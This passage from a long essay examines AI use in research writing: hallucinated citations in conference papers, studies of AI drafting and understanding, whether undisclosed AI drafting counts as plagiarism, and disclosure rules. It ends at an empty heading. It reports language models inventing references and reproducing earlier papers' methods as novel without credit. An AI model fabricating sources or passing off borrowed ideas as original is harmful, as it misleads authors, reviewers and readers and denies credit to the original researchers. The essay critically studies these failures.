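Interviews and exams need the authors' cooperation, but anyone can check a finished paper for hallucinated references. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, did this for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers and confirmed 100 false references. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% either way. One paper contained 13 of the false references. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, yet some of the references should have been easy to spot. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another began with "Firstname Lastname", and several had identification numbers ending in XXXX. Others were partly genuine,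 such as a real article with invented authors.

The NeurIPS board replied that working out the implications would take much more effort. Even if language models had put incorrect references into 1.1% of the papers, it said, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". For example, authors might have given a model part of a citation and asked it to produce a formatted entry. According to Shmatko and colleagues, the conference's policy made hallucinated citations grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

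The computer scientist Jessica Hullman quotes and objects to this statement in an ironically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*. Researchers cite earlier work partly to support their claims, so she thinks conferences should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented experimental result, no matter how many there are, whether they got in by accident, or how likely the main conclusions are to be correct. Authors who let a model handle their citations and leave no time to check the result either don't know what errors models make or don't make accuracy a priority. Machine learning researchers can seldom claim not to know, which leaves the second explanation. Hullman wanted NeurIPS to make clear that it would not tolerate invented references in future, and did not much mind whether it let the 2025 authors correct their papers.

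Her argument is about what a conference should tolerate, not what a false reference implies about the rest of the paper. That depends on whether one concludes that the authors did not check the paper, did not understand it or got it wrong.

An invented reference is the strongest evidence of a failure to check, because anyone who tries to open the work will find that it does not exist. Very likely, nobody tried this with the entry in its final form. arXiv also accepts hallucinated references as evidence that authors did not check a model's output. But the failure may be limited to one entry. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in healthcare at Columbia University, had a chatbot polish a commentary and checked all the references because he knew that such tools invent things. A journal editor then queried one, which turned out to be a false reference that the tool had inserted and Topaz had missed,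 as he told a Chinese reporter, 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The experience led him to audit about 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the worst one he describes, 18 of the 30 references that his team checked were invented. The number of false references therefore matters more as evidence than it does in Hullman's argument, since a careful author might miss one but could hardly miss 18.

A false reference does not prove that the authors used AI either. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and found 295 with at least one reference that did not exist or was seriously wrong, 275 of them from 2025. They traced one invented paper to an entry in Google Scholar, which authors could have copied without using a language model. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found such references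 in up to 6% of papers at some 2025 venues. It acknowledges the same possibility, but points out that authors who copied a false entry still added information they had not verified.

It is harder to infer from a false reference that authors don't understand their paper, because people often assemble the bibliography separately from the argument, and often last. Hullman describes a friend who, just before a deadline, gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that did not exist and listed the friend as an author alongside famous researchers. The friend had been careless, but the error doesn't show whether they understood their own experiments. A commenter on Hullman's post suggested that many researchers see citations as a formality and are happy to delegate them. That attitude may be a fault, but someone who holds it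 may still know the rest of the paper thoroughly.

A false reference also does not show that a paper's conclusions are false. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references and estimated that nearly 147,000 hallucinated ones appeared in four large collections of papers in 2025. Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of the references could not be traced, rather than from a few papers full of invented ones. Still, false references tend to occur alongside other problems. The rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times as high among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as among those they accepted, although moderators do not systematically check reference lists. A false reference is therefore a good reason to examine the rest of the paper more closely. Sakai and colleagues did not assess the quality of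 the papers they identified, and they argue that the authors should correct the references without being penalised.

A clean reference list, however, is very weak evidence that the authors checked anything else. Software can now compare every title with a database, so authors can remove the false references from a paper they have never read.

### Does AI drafting reduce understanding?

People often find out what they think by writing it down. A researcher who tries to explain why a result matters may notice that an experiment lacks a control, or that one step does not follow from the last. If a model writes the explanation fluently, the researcher may miss the gap. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that authors develop and document their own arguments before relying on AI, because doing so helps them work out and consolidate their ideas. It also recommends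 interpreting results before asking AI for other readings, since seeing the AI's version first would influence their own. Its evidence on writing comes from education, where studies have found that writing about a subject helps students learn it.

The best-known experiment on this also used essays. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 participants into three groups of 18, who wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no aid. Each person used the same method for three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. Education Week (2025) reports that 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote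 from an essay they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups.

The difference in quoting is large, but quoting a sentence tests memory. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their own arguments, a better measure of understanding, but did not report the answers. It calculates that a study of this design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and it questions the statistical treatment of the brain recordings. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, even Kosmyna does not think more brain connectivity is necessarily better, because it can mean that someone is deeply engaged or merely overloaded.

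Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers with access to AI learned an unfamiliar programming library less well than those without it. How they used the AI also seemed to matter. But in one trial reviewed in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the group that had used ChatGPT scored a substantial 0.67 standard deviations higher on a skill test taken without it. The useful comparison would be between AI that leaves the thinking to the user and AI that takes it over. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) finds only one adequately large randomised trial that compared how well people later performed without help after using each kind, and its participants were secondary-school students.

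Researchers writing up their own work have received less attention. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports a randomised trial on scientific abstracts, with a simulated peer review. Whether a person or an AI had written the abstract did not significantly affect reviewers' decisions, which depended mainly on how much meaningful editing the authors had done. The trial did not measure how well the authors understood the work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), which is about software developers, notes that no study has traced which practices prevent a loss of understanding outside the classroom. The greCAPTCHA exam could help investigate this by testing researchers on papers they wrote themselves and on papers AI drafted for them.

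Until someone does this, the essay studies are a poor guide to experts. Kosmyna's participants wrote on set topics under time pressure, so they did nearly all their thinking about the topic while writing. A biologist who asks a model to write up an experiment may already have spent a year designing it, repairing it and defending it in lab meetings. The loss of understanding is likely to be greater in philosophy or theoretical work, where researchers may work out the argument only as they write, and for students who are still learning to make arguments.

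Authors can also think a paper through without drafting it, by analysing the data, arguing with colleagues and revising what the model produces. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* says that authors who have already documented their arguments can have AI expand and polish them without losing their understanding. It adds that this help removes a barrier for researchers from countries where English is not the main language, who use it most. Jones, the imaginary professor who supplied the idea and outline and then criticised each draft, would have done plenty of thinking. Someone who gives a model a spreadsheet and asks for a paper leaves the choice of which result matters, and why, to the model. Both papers count as AI-drafted, so AI drafting is weak evidence about what the authors understand.

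### The cost and fairness of testing

Editors could also ask authors for a record of how the text changed, or have them sign a statement.

| Method | Cost | What a good result shows | Who might suffer unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Hours of an editor's time per paper | The author can explain the work and respond to follow-up questions | Nervous authors and those less fluent in the language |
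| Supervised exam | Test centres or remote supervision, plus appeals | The author can explain the work without help | Slow typists, some disabled authors, and co-authors asked about someone else's part |
| Take-home questions | Very little | Someone, or some model, can answer | Authors who answer honestly without AI |
| Drafting history | Record-keeping for authors and inspection for editors | How the text developed | Authors who kept no record, or who used AI openly and understood the result |
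| Signed statement | Almost nothing | The author accepted responsibility | Authors who are candid about what they do not understand |

Interviews provide the best evidence because an editor can rephrase a question or follow up a vague answer. But Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, and he recognised that the method would be hard to extend. At that rate, interviews for all 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take 54,000 to 67,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person.

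An automated exam would take far less of the editors' time, but it could wrongly flag many papers. Suppose a journal used one on 1,000 papers, 100 of which had authors who did not understand them. If the exam misjudged one in five of the other 900, it would wrongly flag 180 papers. Even if it also correctly flagged all 100, nearly two-thirds of the flagged papers would have authors who understood their work. Payan and colleagues accept that a failed exam should not by itself establish that someone broke a rule, and several of their participants wanted human review and a way to contest the result. More time and clearer grading might reduce the errors. Questions would also have to match each author's stated contribution, since three participants in the study faced questions that only a co-author could have answered.

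Drafting histories are a poor test of understanding, although some venues already use them. A history may show that a model produced the text in one go, but not whether the author then spent a month checking it. Such a history would count against the authors in case 1, who understand everything and disclose that AI drafted the paper, while someone who slowly retyped a model's output could produce a convincing record. A signed statement isn't evidence of understanding either, but authors who sign one learn what the venue expects and can't as easily claim later that they didn't know.

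Editors don't need any of these tests for most weak papers. Shah's ten papers were due for rejection before he contacted anyone, and the interviews changed none of those decisions. It makes more sense to question authors when a paper looks good enough to publish but something in it suggests they may not understand it, or when the editors are considering a sanction. Even then, a poor interview would not settle whether the authors had been dishonest, because the students Milano described would fail it while believing they understood their work.

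## Is undisclosed AI drafting a form of plagiarism?

The authors in case 2 understand their paper well enough to pass any interview, but they do not disclose that AI drafted it. People who call this plagiarism may be making any of three accusations, each of which can be true without the others: that the authors plagiarised the AI, that they plagiarised unknown people whose work the AI reproduced, or that they deceived readers about who wrote the text.

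### Plagiarising the AI

Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* family of journals, accused authors who present AI text as their own of plagiarising the AI in a January 2023 editorial, about two months after ChatGPT appeared. Authors in his journals had for years signed a licence certifying that their work was "an original". Thorp wrote that this already ruled out text by ChatGPT, which was "after all, plagiarized from ChatGPT". The journals made this explicit by banning AI-generated text and figures. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the new rule, which made any violation scientific misconduct "no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works".

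The *Science* ban went further than a charge of plagiarism could justify. Plagiarism is a failure to give credit, so giving credit normally prevents it. A historian may borrow a paragraph if she puts it in quotation marks and names its author. But an author who credited every sentence to ChatGPT would still have broken the *Science* rule. Thorp also supported the ban because he thought that most misconduct at his journals came from too little human attention, and that people should express the results of science as well as produce them. Those are reasons for people to write their own papers whether or not anyone has plagiarized ChatGPT.

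The ban lasted less than ten months. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that from 16 November the journals allowed AI-written text if authors mentioned it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and gave the full prompt and the tool's version. Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, said they had begun with a "very restrictive stance" while they waited to see which uses scientists would accept. The new guidelines made authors responsible for "ensuring that there is no plagiarism", an instruction that makes sense only if AI-written text is not plagiarism in itself. *Science* no longer requires a declaration when AI only corrects or refines the language, according to a guide by the MIT Communication Lab (2023), updated in November 2026.

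The US government's definition of plagiarism never supported Thorp's charge. It applies to research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Code of Federal Regulations defines plagiarism as the "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. A language model is not a person, and the definition is written for words that came from somebody who deserved credit for them.

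The same sentence appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2020), and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) kept it when it revised the regulation in September 2024, after chatbots had come into use. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) gives recent technological change as one reason for the revision. In August 2026 the department's Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases, published guidance on generative AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, the guidance tells researchers to find out whether text or ideas from a model were copied from another person's work, and to cite the original, so it treats AI as a way of plagiarising people.

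Universities that follow the federal definition have reached the same conclusion. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* call the undisclosed use of AI to create text for publications or grant documents "not an acceptable practice", but say that in most cases it does not meet the definition of plagiarism.

Definitions that do not mention a person could give a different result. The ACM's begins with "another's writings or other creative work", which might include a machine's, but it ends by referring to "any other person's material". *Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, proposes extending the definition of plagiarism to the work of "another human or machine". It argues that plagiarism harms science as well as the person copied. Whether the source is a human or a machine, readers can no longer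 trace the history of an idea or verify what it rests on, and the people who hire and promote scientists cannot tell what each one contributed.

This is a reasonable case for changing the definition, though it is stronger for ideas than for sentences. If a model writes up an author's own experiment, the sentences have no intellectual history to trace, and the experiment is the evidence for them. The only remaining harm is to evaluation, because a hiring committee may give the author credit for the model's writing.

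Some institutions already include AI in their definitions of plagiarism. According to the University of Oregon's *Using Generative AI*, the university's student conduct code defines plagiarism as presenting "another's material as one's own", including material from AI content generators. For staff, the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine offers medical schools a template, *Policy on Faculty and Preceptor Use of Generative AI in Research*, which classifies pasting in AI-generated text without citing it as both plagiarism and research misconduct. The authors in case 2 would be plagiarists under this policy. The federal regulation allows schools to adopt it, since institutions may also pursue conduct outside the federal definition.

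The broader definition suits students better than researchers. A student's essay is meant to show what the student can do, so it fails if anyone or anything else wrote it. A research paper is mainly meant to report a finding, which is equally true or false whoever wrote the sentences. An institution may still have good reasons to forbid uncredited AI text in papers, but calling such text plagiarism does not mean the AI has lost anything.

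### Copying people through the AI

The people whose writing a model learned from may have a better claim to credit than the model does. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a researcher who gives ChatGPT fragments of an argument and gets back a clear paragraph that seems to express what the researcher was trying to say. The researcher edits it lightly and puts it in a paper. But the paragraph closely follows the argument of an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. The paper doesn't cite Smith, because the researcher has never heard of her and ChatGPT does not mention her.

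During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a language model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting text, including scholarly papers. The numbers come to encode much of what those papers contain, but not which paper contributed what. So when the model later writes a paragraph, it may be unable to identify where the ideas came from, and a source it gives when asked may be wrong.

Earp and colleagues argue that the user's responsibility depends on how Smith's ideas reached the page:

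- **Direct input.** The user gave the model Smith's paper, or one that cites it, and did not read it properly. This is ordinary scholarly negligence, and the user bears most of the blame.
- **Retrieval.** The model found Smith's paper by searching the web or a database. Someone could have traced the source, so the fault may lie in the tool's design or in the user's failure to check.
- **Memory.** The ideas came from what the model absorbed in training, and the connection to Smith may be invisible to everyone.

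It is also least clear that Smith has been wronged when the model draws on memory. The Bible appears so often in training data that a model can reproduce passages word for word. A well-known paper in a small field probably contributed to a paragraph that expresses its central idea. But a single obscure article has a weak influence on any particular output, and the model might have produced the same argument even if Smith had never written hers. That would be closer to two people having the same idea independently than to copying.

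If Smith's paper did shape the paragraph, Earp and colleagues identify two separate wrongs: the researcher gets unearned credit, and Smith is denied credit she earned. Disclosing the AI's part addresses only the first, because even publishing every prompt and unedited output would leave Smith uncited. The missing citation also affects later work. If García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981, readers who don't know about Smith will not find either of them and may repeat the mistake.

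Human colleagues can cause the same problem. A senior researcher who read Smith decades ago and forgot the source may pass on her idea as advice. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia. We can partly blame the colleague for presenting the idea as their own, but it makes no sense to blame a model. Earp and colleagues conclude that part of the responsibility disappears, leaving what seems to be a "perpetratorless crime". In their view, the user has not plagiarised in the conventional sense, because nobody can cite a source they do not know exists.

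That may be too generous to some users. An author who knows that models can reproduce other people's ideas can look for earlier work before claiming an idea as new, and Earp and colleagues themselves suggest treating AI output as a draft that needs a literature search. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University and David Resnik of the NIH put more weight on this duty in a *Nature Machine Intelligence* commentary of 18 May 2026. According to Northwestern University's summary, *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026), they argue that word-for-word copying is becoming less of a problem because AI tools rephrase so easily, but the output may still contain someone else's idea without credit. A user who skips background research and careful review may never notice.

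Hosseini and Resnik want definitions of research misconduct to state that a person can commit it when using generative AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) already has such a rule. As quoted by Ohio State, it covers misconduct committed "directly or through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI. Authors therefore can't excuse misconduct by blaming the AI, but the rule does not settle how thoroughly they must search for earlier work. Under the federal regulation, misconduct has to be intentional, knowing or reckless. An author who takes a method from a chatbot and publishes it as new without any search looks reckless, while one who searches properly and misses an obscure article from 1975 does not.

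### How often do models borrow ideas?

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language processing to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents produced by AI. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these, all new research proposals, on 12 topics with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a system from an earlier study. The other 14 were examples already made public by developers of such systems: four proposals from the earlier study and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to confirm each case.

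Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Seven scored 5 and five scored 4. Including cases where the authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. Five of the 12 were among the 14 published examples rather than the new proposals.

One published example, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Every part of its method matched a part of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, but in different words. It called their weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are connected, a "resonance graph". Lin and colleagues agreed that it was plagiarism. Experts in the earlier study had reviewed the same proposal for novelty and had not noticed the plagiarism.

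Plagiarism software did much worse than the experts. Turnitin, a widely used commercial service, did not identify the source of any confirmed case, and OpenScholar, a search system for academic papers, identified only one. Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. They tested Turnitin and OpenScholar on 36 of these, and both missed all of them. Language models that could search an academic database did better on the full set, with 51.3% correct for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68.5% for GPT-4o. Both models recognised about 89% of the copies when given the original paper alongside, so the main difficulty was finding the original.

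The 24% figure needs some care because Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism and search for it, which may have encouraged them to see similarities. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more, but the 24% already accounts for this. A peer reviewer objected that, without human-written papers for comparison, the study could not show that AI copies more than people do. In reply, Gupta and Pruthi collected plagiarism complaints from old peer reviews of 990 human-written papers and found rates between 0.8% and 6.3% at four conferences. But those reviewers had not been told to look for copying, and the experts who missed the resonance graph show how much difference that makes. The true gap between AI and human authors could be much smaller.

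The study also used models from 2024 and asked them to invent the research. Its results are most relevant to authors who get their method or central argument from an AI. They are less relevant to someone like Jones, who brought her own idea to the model, though Smith's case shows that a model can also introduce borrowed ideas while helping to develop an argument.

Authors who fully understand their paper can still commit this kind of plagiarism. A researcher could study the resonance graph until they could derive every step, defend every choice and say where the method would fail, without learning that Lin and colleagues had published it under another name. This researcher would score high on the greCAPTCHA exam. Understanding does help with the search for earlier work, because someone who sees that a resonance graph is a weighted adjacency matrix knows what else to look for, but they still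 have to do the search.

### Deceiving readers about who wrote the text

Even if a model copied nobody, readers may wrongly believe that the authors wrote the paper. Ghostwriting creates the same false belief, but ghostwriters usually consent and are paid, so the author has not stolen from them. *Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI* says that many researchers still consider ghostwritten papers unethical. It accepts making the writer an author, or stating that a ghostwriter produced the text and naming them, as honest arrangements. It says there is "no clean way" to have a machine write a paper, since AI cannot be an author. But the second arrangement seems to provide one, because authors can name the model and say what it wrote.

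It has long been common in medicine for drug companies to pay medical writers to draft reports of clinical trials, which the researchers then revise and sign. Journals accept this if the researchers name the writer and disclose who paid. It becomes ghostwriting when they hide the writer's role. The concealment matters partly because readers would be more wary of a favourable paper if they knew the manufacturer had paid for the drafting. A researcher who uses a chatbot usually has no such sponsor to hide, so undisclosed AI drafting withholds less from readers. But readers may still credit the authors with writing, and perhaps thinking, that the authors did not do.

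The federal definition of plagiarism includes copying that "materially misleads the reader regarding the contributions of the author". Undisclosed AI drafting can mislead readers in this way, but the definition also requires the words to come from another person's work. If no other person's work was copied, giving readers a false impression of who did what is misrepresentation rather than plagiarism.

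Undisclosed AI drafting is more like self-plagiarism, which researchers already recognise as a wrong, than like theft. Authors commit self-plagiarism when they reuse their own published work and present it as new. They can hardly steal from themselves, and ORI quotes the view that the essence of self-plagiarism is an attempt to deceive the reader. The federal regulation excludes self-plagiarism from research misconduct, but journals still object to it.

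Members of the public seem to care about undeserved credit even when nothing has been stolen. *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) reports five experiments in which 1,705 participants in the United States read about Emma, who entered a poetry contest with a poem she had not written. In the first experiment, they rated how immoral this was from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.18 when she took the poem from a little-known blog, 5.67 when she got it from ChatGPT and 5.65 when she got it from a willing friend. In later experiments, participants judged Emma's behaviour more harshly if the friend or the blogger had refused permission, but not if ChatGPT had refused. When every source gave permission, the differences disappeared.

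The participants therefore did not treat ChatGPT as a victim, but they still strongly disapproved of Emma. Brake and colleagues conclude that people object both to harming a creator and to benefiting falsely from someone else's work. But the false benefit is unusually clear in a poetry contest, because the judges are rewarding the words themselves. In research, the ICMJE criteria let someone be an author without drafting any of the text, so being named on a paper does not guarantee that a person wrote its sentences.

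How much undisclosed AI drafting misleads readers depends on who they assume wrote the paper. A philosopher's readers probably expect the prose to be the philosopher's own. Readers of a trial report with 40 authors know that most of the 40 wrote little or none of it, but may still assume that one of them did. As AI drafting becomes common, fewer readers will assume even that, so not disclosing it will deceive fewer people. But authors who tell a journal that they did not use AI when they did have lied, whatever readers expect.

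Bor Luen Tang, a biochemist at the National University of Singapore, thinks misrepresentation is too mild a word for undeclared AI writing. In *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* (2025), Tang argues that it can amount to falsification, which the federal definition describes as manipulating research materials or processes, or changing data, so that the record does not accurately represent the research. In Tang's view, authors who contribute little to an AI-generated manuscript misrepresent where its content came from, and if they do not verify it, they also misrepresent how reliable it is. Tang would give them "no second chance" and admits that some readers may find the idea extreme.

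The argument is strongest for unchecked papers, where the authors vouch for claims they have no reason to believe, and much weaker for case 2, where the authors verified everything. If people ran the experiment and the paper reports it accurately, letting a model write the sentences doesn't change the data or how people obtained them. Tang's argument would be stronger if AI had also analysed the data and the authors had hidden that, because readers need to know how the authors got their results to judge them. ORI takes a similar view of data. According to the University of Arizona's summary, undisclosed or inaccurately described use of AI to generate or process research data may be evidence of fabrication or falsification.

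### What depends on the label

In case 1, the authors disclosed the AI drafting, so they have not deceived readers and have given the AI any credit it might deserve. In case 2, the authors did not disclose it. They have plagiarised the AI under AACOM's definition but not under the federal one. If readers or the journal expected to be told, their main fault is misrepresentation. In both cases, the authors could still have plagiarised another researcher through the model, because disclosure doesn't affect whether the text contains someone else's ideas.

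Calling undisclosed AI drafting plagiarism changes who deals with it. At Ohio State, a credible allegation of plagiarism goes to the Office of Research Compliance for review under the university's misconduct policy. An allegation of undisclosed AI text goes to the sponsor or the author's college, which decides whether the author broke the sponsor's or publisher's rules. Tang describes a similar difference at journals, where editors who see a breach of journal policy may just reject the paper or, if they have already published it, let the authors add a declaration in a correction. Editors who see misconduct are more likely to retract the paper and inform the authors' employer. Tang wants the stronger label partly because these consequences would deter people who mass-produce papers with AI.

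The penalties for misconduct can end a career. Northwestern University lists retraction, loss of current funding, exclusion from future grants, dismissal and loss of academic degrees. To find misconduct under the federal regulation, an institution must show it is more likely than not that the author departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Even then, the departure is not misconduct unless it is also fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. These categories are narrower than they may sound. According to the University of Arizona, even a hallucinated reference may not count as fabricated data unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review.

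Authors can also face serious penalties without a finding of plagiarism. NIH (2026) does not treat grant applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, and will not consider them for funding. If it detects AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the matter to the Office of Research Integrity and at the same time disallow costs, withhold future awards or end the grant. These rules apply to proposals, where applicants seek money for an idea, so they don't show how a journal should treat a finished paper.

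The label also affects what an accuser has to prove. Someone who alleges ordinary plagiarism can put the paper beside its source, as Gupta and Pruthi did, and let others compare them. An AI-drafted paper has no published original to compare, only a chat log the author may have deleted. The University of Arizona asks its researchers to keep all chat logs in case someone questions their work, but an author who hides AI drafting has little reason to volunteer them. ORI says an institution needs more than an AI detector's result to prove misconduct. Even a medical school that had adopted AACOM's policy would therefore struggle to prove misconduct by the authors in case 2 unless they admitted what they had done.

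## Must authors disclose AI drafting if they stand behind the text?

The authors in case 2 have checked their paper, understand it and accept responsibility for it, but they do not say that AI drafted it. Whether they should disclose this depends on what reviewers and readers could do with the information and what happens to authors who provide it.

### What a disclosure is for

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives four reasons for disclosing the use of AI systems that can carry out research independently. Disclosure shows readers who or what deserves credit, gives other researchers the information they need to evaluate and reproduce the work, gives anyone who later investigates a problem a record to start from, and gives the public more reason to trust the research. The last three reasons apply more to AI that did the research than to AI that wrote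 it up. If a model decided which patients to exclude from an analysis, other researchers need to know that to repeat the study properly, but they don't need to know who wrote the sentence reporting the exclusion.

Ralf Jung gave a more practical reason in Balzer's thread on the Types Forum. Language models and people make different kinds of mistakes, and reviewers don't have time to check everything from scratch. A reviewer who knows that a model generated a paper can focus on the parts of the formal argument most likely to be wrong. Balzer agreed, and suggested putting the declaration in the submission form, where reviewers would see it.

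Jung's reason holds even when the authors stand behind the text, because a reviewer cannot see how carefully they checked it. But the disclosure has to be specific, because a reviewer who learns only that "an LLM helped write this paper" still doesn't know which of its twelve lemmas to reread. Jung thought machine-checked proofs would help even more.

Disclosure may also help authors. Perlis, who has studied disclosure at the JAMA Network's medical journals, told MedPage Today that the disclosure question makes authors "at least momentarily consider" their responsibility for the whole article, according to a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, add that a statement made at submission can help authors if an AI-text detector later overestimates how much of the paper a model wrote.

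Disclosure doesn't show whether the authors understand their paper. Mirończuk argues that even a full account of how authors used a model, including the safeguards they say they applied, cannot establish that they could defend the resulting claims. Authors could publish every prompt and still be in case 3.

### Naming people instead of tools

As an alternative, Fonseca proposed the life-science practice of stating which author is responsible for what. Fonseca's two examples put authors' initials beside tasks such as methodology, software, data curation and "writing – original draft". Each author might use language models differently but would be accountable for the result, and Fonseca thought this accountability was the proper basis for both trust and penalties.

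An editor can see from a contribution statement whom to question about the regression or the proof, but not from a list of software. The statement also fits Michael Shulman's standard, under which at least one author must understand each part. But it adds nothing when a paper has one author, as many of the suspect submissions at TMLR did. Conferences with anonymous review may also keep it from reviewers. ACM FAccT (2026), the author guide for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, tells authors to leave contribution statements out of the version under review.

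If a model wrote the draft, an author's initials beside the entry for the original draft also give a false impression, unless everyone understands them to mean "answers for" rather than "wrote". To be accurate, authors would have to leave the entry blank or mention the model, which would disclose the AI drafting.

*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, a blog post by a general co-chair of the ACM's 2027 conference on recommender systems, rejects all special statements about AI use. It calls them a "ritual confession" and argues that authors may not know when they have used AI, since it is now built into code editors, search engines, reference managers and spreadsheets. For research that AI agents carry out, the post instead calls for detailed logs of prompts, settings, failed runs and discarded results. Someone trying to reproduce an experiment would find these much more useful than a sentence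 in the acknowledgements. The post ends by disclosing that an AI wrote most of it, in about an hour of its author's time, and that the author takes full responsibility.

Some researchers who once supported mandatory disclosure have changed their minds. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, answer three arguments that they or others had made for it:

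- **It stops people taking credit for a machine's work.** They reply that writing tools are becoming as ordinary as word processors, which nobody acknowledges, and that authors cannot keep track of what each tool contributed.
- **It helps readers evaluate the claims.** This would require authors to identify the affected passages and the prompts. In practice they write a blanket statement.
- **It helps editors enforce their policies.** Editors have little to enforce, since journals allow AI to help with writing, and they often cannot detect it when authors say nothing.

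Hosseini and colleagues make this case only for AI that revises existing text. They exclude text that a model writes from scratch, because the model draws on earlier publications and obscures where the ideas came from. But blanket statements are as uninformative about drafting as they are about revision, and journals find drafting just as hard to prove. The argument about credit is weaker for drafting, since a model that writes a whole discussion section has done more than a spelling checker does.

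A disclosure rule still guides honest authors even if editors can't enforce it. Journals can't verify most of what authors tell them, and Perlis said they have to trust authors about AI as they do about other disclosures. Such a rule is bad only if the information is of little use or if disclosing it puts honest authors at a disadvantage.

### Which uses matter?

Resnik and Hosseini proposed a division in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* (2025). As Mirończuk summarises it, disclosure should be:

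- **mandatory** when the use is "intentional and substantial", meaning that AI produces evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions, or directly shapes the text;
- **optional** for uses that depend on context, such as editing, finding references, brainstorming or getting feedback on existing ideas;
- **unnecessary** for incidental uses, such as accepting a suggested phrase or using a larger system with a model somewhere inside it.

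This division answers much of the objection that AI is everywhere, because nobody would have to report the model inside a spreadsheet. Disclosure would be mandatory for AI drafting and optional for copy-editing. Papers that began as a person's sentences and went through many rounds of AI revision are harder to classify, and their authors may not remember how the text was produced. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people did creative writing and idea-generation tasks. A week later, participants often misremembered whether they or the AI had produced a particular idea or sentence, especially if they had worked on the task with the AI.

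Computer scientists seem less concerned about drafting than Resnik and Hosseini. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 of them to rate the need to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). Participants rated each task three times: with no information about human involvement, with an author who did most of the work and closely checked the AI's output, and with an AI that did most of the work under loose supervision.

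Drafting parts of a paper scored just under 3, about the same as writing code, while generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and editing for readability scored below 2.5. Across all tasks, close human involvement reduced the rating by 0.44 points and loose supervision raised it by 0.49. Participants therefore considered how closely authors supervised the AI, although they disagreed widely with one another. They were volunteers, recruited mainly through professional networks and mailing lists, and probably had stronger opinions than most. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, so disclosing AI drafting would only be "recommended".

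### How many authors disclose?

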